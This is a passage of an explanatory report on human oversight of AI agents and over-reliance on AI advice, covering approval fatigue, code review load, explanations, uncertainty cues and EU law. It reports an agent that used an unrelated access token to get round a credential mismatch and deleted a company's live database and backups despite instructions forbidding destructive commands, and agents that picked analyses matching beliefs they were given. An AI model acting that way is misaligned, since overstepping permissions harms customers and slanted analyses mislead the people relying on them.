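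### Where an agent's preferences come from

In the trial, the agents' preferences were set at random and differed between analysts, so they did not push all the reports towards one conclusion. Outside the laboratory, an agent's preference may come from its training or from the way a user describes the problem. If many teams use a model with the same default preference, their agreement may look like independent confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of such a "false consensus".

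*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) tested how much an agent's stated beliefs affect its analysis. The researchers gave agents personas with opposing prior beliefs about questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Agents with opposing beliefs reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. After trying several analyses, they tended to choose one that matched the belief they had been given.

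The wording of a task can have a similar effect without any persona. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents estimated whether an exposure affected the risk of a disease. The numbers stayed the same, but the description changed so that a harmful effect either matched what people already believe, as with alcohol, or contradicted it. The rate at which agents reached the same conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between the two versions.

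The agents could do this because nobody had told them which variables to adjust for. Some variables, such as follow-up visits and use of medication, came after the exposure. If alcohol causes an illness that leads to more visits, adjusting for visits can hide part of alcohol's effect. Telling the agents to estimate the total effect reduced the gap to 72 points. Also telling them which variables came after the exposure reduced it to 54. Even with both instructions, more than half of the framing's effect remained.

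*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that telling two coding agents that immigration reduces support for social policy barely changed their results when they tested that claim. Both agents' average estimates moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Human teams had already analysed the same data, and the teams that believed the claim had produced estimates that leaned towards it.

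These results need not conflict, because an agent may ignore a stated opinion when the data give a clear result or the usual method is well known, but rely on prior beliefs when the choice of method is open. The studies also used different tasks and introduced the belief in different ways, so none of them shows how large the effect would be on a given job.

The risk in delegating an analysis is that the user and the agent could influence each other. The user might describe the problem in a way that suggests an answer, the agent might choose a method that produces it, and the user might then take the result as support for what they already thought. The trial with the analysts tested whether an agent's preference influences a person, and the other three studies tested whether a stated belief or a description influences an agent. An experiment on the whole loop would have to vary users' initial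 beliefs and trace their effects through to the report.

### How soon a mistake comes to light

The professions differ in how easily someone can find out that the model's output was wrong. The times and costs in this table are rough judgments.

| Work | Example of a problem | What would expose it | When it usually comes to light | Cost of checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code that crashes | Running it | Within minutes | Very low |
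| Law | A decision that does not exist | Looking it up | Weeks later, if an opponent or judge looks | Low |
| Consulting | Advice based on a misread spreadsheet | Redoing the analysis | After the client has acted, if ever | High |
| Recruitment | Rejecting a strong applicant | Seeing the applicant do the job | Almost never | Very high |
| Data analysis | A result that depends on one defensible choice | Repeating the analysis with the other choice | Only if someone asks | Low, if an agent can repeat it |

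Each profession also has mistakes that belong in another row. A program can pass every test and still have a design that makes it expensive to change two years later. A lawyer can lose because of a weak argument, even if every decision it cites is real, and may blame the judge instead of the argument.

Recruiters get especially misleading feedback because they see how well their hires perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. If an AI wrongly rejects many good applicants, the recruiter may see only satisfactory hires and trust the AI more. Dell'Acqua could measure accuracy because every applicant had already taken a mathematics test, but a working recruiter does not have that information.

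A lawyer can check a citation in a few minutes before filing, but if the judge is the one who finds a mistake in it, the lawyer may be fined and the client may lose the case. An easy check protects people only if it happens before they act and the person responsible for it has a reason to do it.

Analysts have the least opportunity to learn from experience. A programmer will become more careful with an assistant that keeps suggesting code that crashes, but an analyst who lets an agent choose between two defensible measures will never see the choice fail, and so even after years would have no reason to question the next suggestion.

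## Why is a long agent run harder to oversee than a single answer?

People usually learn how far to trust a model from short tasks, because they can check those. Suppose someone has given an agent 30 one-step jobs and every result was right. An agent that gets 9.5% of its steps wrong would produce 30 right results in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only step error rates above 9.5%. With a 9.5% error rate, the agent would finish a 20-step task without an error only 14% of the time.

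| Faultless one-step results | Highest step error rate still plausible | Success on a 20-step task at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 94% |

The last column is the pessimistic end of the range. After 30 correct results, someone who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would expect the agent to finish 61% of its 20-step tasks. That is still much less than one might assume from 30 successes in a row.

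The calculation also assumes that the person noticed every mistake. If they missed half, 30 results that looked right are compatible with an error rate of 19%, and at that rate the chance of finishing 20 steps falls to about 1.5%.

To be 95% confident that an agent will succeed at least 90% of the time on a 20-step task, a tester needs to see it complete 569 steps without an error. Seeing it complete the whole task 29 times without a failure gives the same assurance with about as many steps, and doesn't assume that the error rate stays the same as the task goes on. Short trials can also mislead, as some early DELEGATE-52 scores did.

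### Rare errors and attention

Someone who reviews an agent's steps one at a time has to watch for rare errors. If 1% of the steps are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all unread is right 99 times in 100 and may never find out about the one mistake.

Claude Code originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad.

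An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than people at work, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session could partly reflect differences between testers. Even so, the command was meant to be obvious, and most errors in an agent's work are less obvious.

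A visible failure may restore people's attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a silent defect in two, where it was wrong but passed the check. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

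Only six people had that gap between failure and defect, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. Participants also fixed about the same share of silent defects before seeing a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%).

### What the finished work hides

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers had planted the defects, so these results depend little on which model wrote the code.

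In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but in 23 of these they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In five other cases, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

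That task involved a single function and a complete list of requirements. A long run involves many more choices, and often nobody has written down the right ones. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, which changes the population the analysis describes. The choice may be reasonable, but the evidence for it is scattered through messages, tool results and intermediate files.

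Sun and colleagues also tested whether another model could find such choices for the user. They took real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions, cut off the record before the objection, and asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, to identify the decision. The best score on any measure was 0.61 out of 1. The target was always a decision that the user had objected to, so the scores don't measure how well the models find problems that users never notice.

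*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that without such help, users have to either rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or read through the record of its actions themselves. Someone who receives the work second-hand may not even have that record. In the trial with the 50 analysts, few written justifications mentioned that an agent had argued for the chosen option.

### When checking takes as long as the work

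Reading the record takes time that delegation was supposed to save. Participants in the Python experiment took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, so the difference overstates the time needed for checking alone.

The burden of oversight is easier to see across a whole organisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90%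 of them as written by AI. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. The number with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, so the total amount of careful human review did not fall. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

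Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick follow-up fix. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though neither measure would reveal a defect that nobody had noticed. The evidence comes from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. Its developers used Cursor and Claude Code while Anthropic released models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but the data don't show which model wrote which change.

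Existing oversight often depends on short runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much review a system needs.

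### When nobody can step in in time

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when a credential did not match. The agent looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file.

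The agent then deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions had prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

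These accounts draw heavily on a public post by the founder, Jer Crane. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped to restore the data, so it may not all have been lost for good. But customers still went hours without being able to use the database. A person who reviewed the agent's work only at the end of the task would have found the mistake easily, but customers would already have lost access.

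Whether a mistake can be reversed can depend on things outside the task. PocketOS had backups, but the same call could delete them. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a law professor who asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got the files back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them.

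Irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If they were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would contain 0.8 of them on average. Claude classified each action from its context, which may not always show whether a working backup exists.

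### What a check is worth

The comparison in the recruiter example, between the expected saving from a check and its cost, also applies to an agent's steps. If e is the probability that a step is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error in time, and L is the loss if it goes through, then a check that costs c is worthwhile when

e × d × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to make a payment that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong payment would lose $50,000. The table applies the rule to reviewers with different catch rates. Two of the rates come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands and are only illustrations, since people may be better or worse at checking payments.

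| Reviewer | Chance of catching the error | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 50% | $250 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | $68 |
| Reviewer who usually defers to the agent | 10% | $50 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | $25 |
| Reviewer who approves everything | 0% | $0 |

If the review takes $100 of someone's time, it is a good investment with the careful reviewer and a waste with any of the others. A review by someone who always defers is worthless, but the organisation still pays for it and may believe it has a safeguard.

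L should include only the loss that the reviewer can still prevent. If someone looks at the payment a day later, when the bank can recover only $10,000, even the careful reviewer's check is worth $50. When later work depends on an early choice, L includes that later work. In the attrition exercise, checking the definition of "left the company" would have been worth far more than checking any single line of the code that followed.

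The rule also shows why approving every step can be a poor use of attention. Suppose only the payment in a 100-step run can do serious harm. Glancing at every step costs $100, at $1 each, and is worth $50 if a glance has a 10% chance of catching a wrong payment. Spending the same $100 on one careful check of the payment is worth $250. But this works only if someone knows beforehand which step is dangerous. At PocketOS, the dangerous step came during a routine task that was not supposed to touch the live system.

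The rule leaves out false alarms, as did the first formula for automated checks. It also treats e as known, although the 30 faultless results above were too few to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 9%.

### Complacency or better-aimed supervision?

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience with an agent. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

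If manual approval catches as few dangerous commands as it did among Anthropic's testers, dropping it would let few more through, and users could spend the time on better checks. They may already be doing some of this. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. People apparently pay attention when a decision is large enough to think about, although they may also reject plans more often because a plan leaves more room for disagreement.

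The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it seems. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. By Claude's classification, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations too. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and some users may just have changed the setting once they knew the product. Only heavy users reach 750 sessions, and they may have differed from other users to begin with.

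Human involvement was also less common in more complex work. Customers' agents had some human involvement in 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a human who was not there. The drop makes more sense if approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows than if people mainly watch the work most likely to go wrong.

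Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggests that less frequent intervention can accompany better results. A typical prompt led to 12 actions when it came from an expert and about five when it came from a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. It judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made the user look more expert.

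Expertise in that study means knowledge of the subject, not experience with the agent. The Python experiment measured both. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. With 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But if the result holds, people who let agents run freely because they have used them for hundreds of sessions can't necessarily spot what goes wrong.

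He and colleagues' data fit an explanation other than complacency or better-targeted review. Reviewers at the company wrote as many commented reviews as before, but the amount of code grew. The data don't show whether reviewers chose the most important changes to read closely.

The value of supervision depends on d, the share of errors that people catch in time, which counts of approvals or interruptions don't measure. Anthropic measured d for testers who approved actions one at a time. To run a comparable test with experienced users, researchers could plant harmless errors in long runs on the users' own projects, have half the users approve each action and the other half watch and interrupt, and count the errors each group stopped before they took effect.

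## What helps people rely on a model only when it is right?

A remedy for over-reliance should lead people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting as much additional right advice. Someone who ignores the model avoids its mistakes but also loses the benefit of its right advice. The two effects have to be compared as numbers of decisions, not percentages, because right advice is usually far more common than wrong advice.

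The insurance handler's model was right on 80 claims out of 100. If a new procedure cuts her acceptance of wrong advice from 75% to 55%, she avoids four errors. But if it also cuts her acceptance of right advice from 90% to 85%, she makes four new ones, and her total number of errors stays the same. The table shows how far acceptance of right advice can fall before it cancels the benefit of the same 20-point fall in acceptance of wrong advice. It assumes that each decision has two options and that all mistakes are equally harmful.

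| Accuracy of the model | Fall in acceptance of right advice that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points |
| 95% | 1.1 points |
| 99% | 0.2 points |

A remedy that helps with a weak model can therefore hurt with a strong one, even if people respond to it in the same way. If following wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the limits are five times as high.

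### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

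When the AI was better at the task than people, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (0.46). One of the studies used an AI with 73% accuracy on two different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

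Comparing the person and AI together with whichever does better alone is a demanding test, since nobody can be sure beforehand which one that will be. It is also slightly unfair to the combination, because even if the two are equally good, chance will put one ahead in any given experiment, and the analysis uses that one as the standard. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

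Most of those experiments did not involve language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

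*AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. It also found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. People can also improve by accepting more advice from an AI that is better than they are, so these gains don't show that explanations helped people notice errors.

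### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether a small obstacle could make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

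The obstacles made participants less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but some still followed wrong advice when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the obstacles also made participants less likely to accept correct suggestions.

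*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of when a language model gives its advice. Seventy physicians in the United States worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 in December 2024 and January 2025. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, gave the model the case along with their answers, and then kept or revised them. The model also compared the two analyses and commented on where they differed.

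| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Deciding before seeing the analysis had no benefit in this trial, and may have slightly worsened the decisions that matter most to patients.

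One likely reason is that the model was usually right, so physicians would score higher in whichever sequence made them defer to it more. Everett and colleagues did not report how often each group accepted wrong advice, so answering first may still have protected physicians when the model was wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis and fell in 12.

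The trial also found that the physician's answer could influence GPT-4, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering what the physician had written. The model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 cases where it had been given the physician's answers, compared with 3% of 29 matching cases where it had not. A physician who takes the model's agreement as confirmation may therefore be counting her own opinion twice. She could avoid this by giving the model only the case, in a separate conversation.

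Physicians in this trial gained more from GPT-4 than those in Goh's earlier trial, which used the same cases and scoring and found almost no benefit. Everett and colleagues credit the customised system. But they also required physicians to paste in the whole case, and only 8% of the physicians were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the physicians who later revised them, so some of that group's improvement could come from reconsidering the case.

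### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can help people catch a mistake only if they read it critically, which takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right. In some earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as long as doing the task. For example, an AI might estimate the calories in a meal and justify the figure with an estimate for each ingredient, but those estimates are no easier to verify than the total.

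Explanations can reduce over-reliance on a model when they make its answers easier to check. Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check also reduced over-reliance more. By the same reasoning, a legal citation that links to the exact paragraph is more useful than a long argument that the decision is relevant. However, a maze has a clear right answer, and few professional judgments are as easy to verify.

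*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written by GPT-4, using 101 US radiologists who were given 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The ranges in the table cover both cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

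| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw an AI diagnosis with a step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw a step-by-step argument as when they saw only a diagnosis. The advantage over seeing only a diagnosis seems to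 have come from radiologists accepting more correct advice, and from the advice being correct more often.

The figures for wrong advice also come from few cases, since 80% accuracy on 20 cases means only four errors. GPT-4 made different errors in each format, and some may have been easier to believe than others. When the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

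Other evidence on explanations in medicine is mixed. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another experiment, explanations made physicians agree with diagnoses more often even though the explanations contained errors.

### What the model can do

A model's answers could include statements of uncertainty, which would help most if they appeared mainly in wrong answers. In the earlier example, the model answered 40 of 100 questions with lower confidence, and 24 of those 40 answers were right. If each of the 40 began with "I'm not sure" and the reader rejected half of them at random, she would avoid 8 wrong answers but lose 12 right ones. Although the statements would accurately reflect the model's lower confidence, they would do more harm than good unless she responded by checking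 those answers.

User studies suggest that the way a model words its doubts affects how much people rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Participants still followed some wrong answers. There is less evidence that showing confidence as a number helps. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that it made no significant difference on average, and Buçinca and colleagues counted it among the simple designs that reduced over-reliance less than their obstacles did.

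A system can highlight the parts of an answer that need attention instead of expressing doubt about the whole answer. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this with 30 programmers. They worked faster and made more targeted edits when the code they were most likely to need to edit was highlighted, but highlighting the words to which the model had given the lowest probability did not help. A model may give a low probability to each of several equally good variable names, so low probability is a poor sign of an error.

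Listing alternatives carries the risk seen in the radiology trial. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis first in 13 of the 20 cases and lower down in another three.

A more demanding format also states when each alternative would be right. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested a system that lists possible treatments, what doctors must establish before starting each one, and what to do if that fails. They collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians. Plans made with the system scored about 13 points higher than unaided plans, and 5 points higher than plans made with reference material alone, on a 100-point measure of how fully they covered experts' requirements.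 The system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it. The study measured completeness, so it does not show whether physicians rejected the system's mistakes. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a medical technology company.

An agent can also ask for permission, preferably only before the few steps where an error would do serious harm, because people catch few errors when it asks at every step. But an agent that doesn't recognise a step as dangerous won't ask about it.

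Finally, a model can decline to answer. Bokov and colleagues cite work in which systems for medical text became more reliable by abstaining when they were unsure. If the model in the example declined the 40 questions it was less certain about, its accuracy on the rest would rise from 72% to 80%, but someone else would have to answer those 40. The overall result would improve only if that person got more than 60% of them right. A benchmark that reports accuracy only on the questions a model answered leaves out the work of answering the others.

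### Training, incentives and responsibility

A warning that AI can make mistakes does not show which recommendations are wrong. If it lowered the insurance handler's acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong advice, she would reject two more wrong recommendations and eight more right ones. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the system could be wrong, so their trial could not measure the reminder's effect.

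Training has the same weakness if it teaches only that models are fallible. The physicians in Qazi's trial had received AI training, and wrong advice still misled them. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompting doctors as they made a decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about biases beforehand. Practice with quick feedback may help more, since the trivia teams learned to choose between agents that way. Knowledge of the subject may also help, since advanced Python programmers fixed many more silent defects than beginners.

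Larger rewards for correct answers reduced over-reliance in one of Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, but in the film-trivia experiments, money did little to make people with AI say "I don't know". Rewards can help by making it worthwhile to check an answer, but only if people have a way to check it.

Telling people that they are responsible may also be too general. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 96 physicians on a Chinese online platform diagnosed 10 written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's advice and could revise their answer if the advice differed. Each group read a different statement about responsibility.

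| Who is responsible | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| The physician, fully | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers, equally | 49.6% |
| A prompt about responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

A prompt at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Accuracy was lower with equal responsibility, but this could be chance (P = 0.07).

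The results suggest that the prompt affected which advice physicians accepted, not just how much. Accepting more advice could also have helped if GPT-5.2 was usually right, but physicians in the equal-responsibility group revised their answers at a similar rate and finished 22 points lower. Confirming this would require separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, which Liu and Wu do not report. Each group had only 24 physicians, and the researchers warn that people may stop noticing such prompts over time. A prompt that appears only after a disagreement also cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

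### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

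These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Being aware of automation bias, like a general warning, is a weak safeguard because a reviewer can know about the bias and still not know which outputs are wrong. Article 14's requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is stronger. An organisation could test this by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject, though the article does not prescribe such a test.

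### Can a human reviewer make a poor system look safe?

Ben Green examined 41 human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because the presence of a reviewer legitimises faulty or controversial systems and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

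Suppose officials working alone make the wrong decision in 15% of benefit claims, and an agency considers a system that is wrong in 30%. Nobody would accept the system without human review, so the agency adds a reviewer who catches one in ten of its errors, which lowers the error rate to 27%. If adding her persuades the agency to adopt the system, it will make nearly twice as many errors as the officials did alone. The agency can also blame her for approving the decision when a claimant complains.

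One reply is that this calls for better reviewers, not fewer. The bird study showed that people can improve on an AI when they are good at the task. Reviewers also serve purposes that accuracy scores don't measure. They can listen to a claimant who has facts the system never received, and they give the claimant someone to appeal to. But they can do this only if they have the time and authority to change the decision.

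Green accepts part of this reply in his proposal. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and undergo public review before adopting it. In the example, the agency would have to show beforehand that its reviewer catches far more than one error in ten. He therefore disagrees with defenders of oversight mainly about who has to prove that it works, and when.

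A different objection is that human review may make a good system worse. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, an August 2026 article in the journal *JAMA* predicts that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors, or doctors using AI, at five cognitive tasks. This is a forecast, and better decisions do not guarantee better health. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. If AI alone proves more accurate at some task, a reviewer who overrules it too often will harm patients, and a hospital will need a reason other than accuracy to keep her in charge of the decision.
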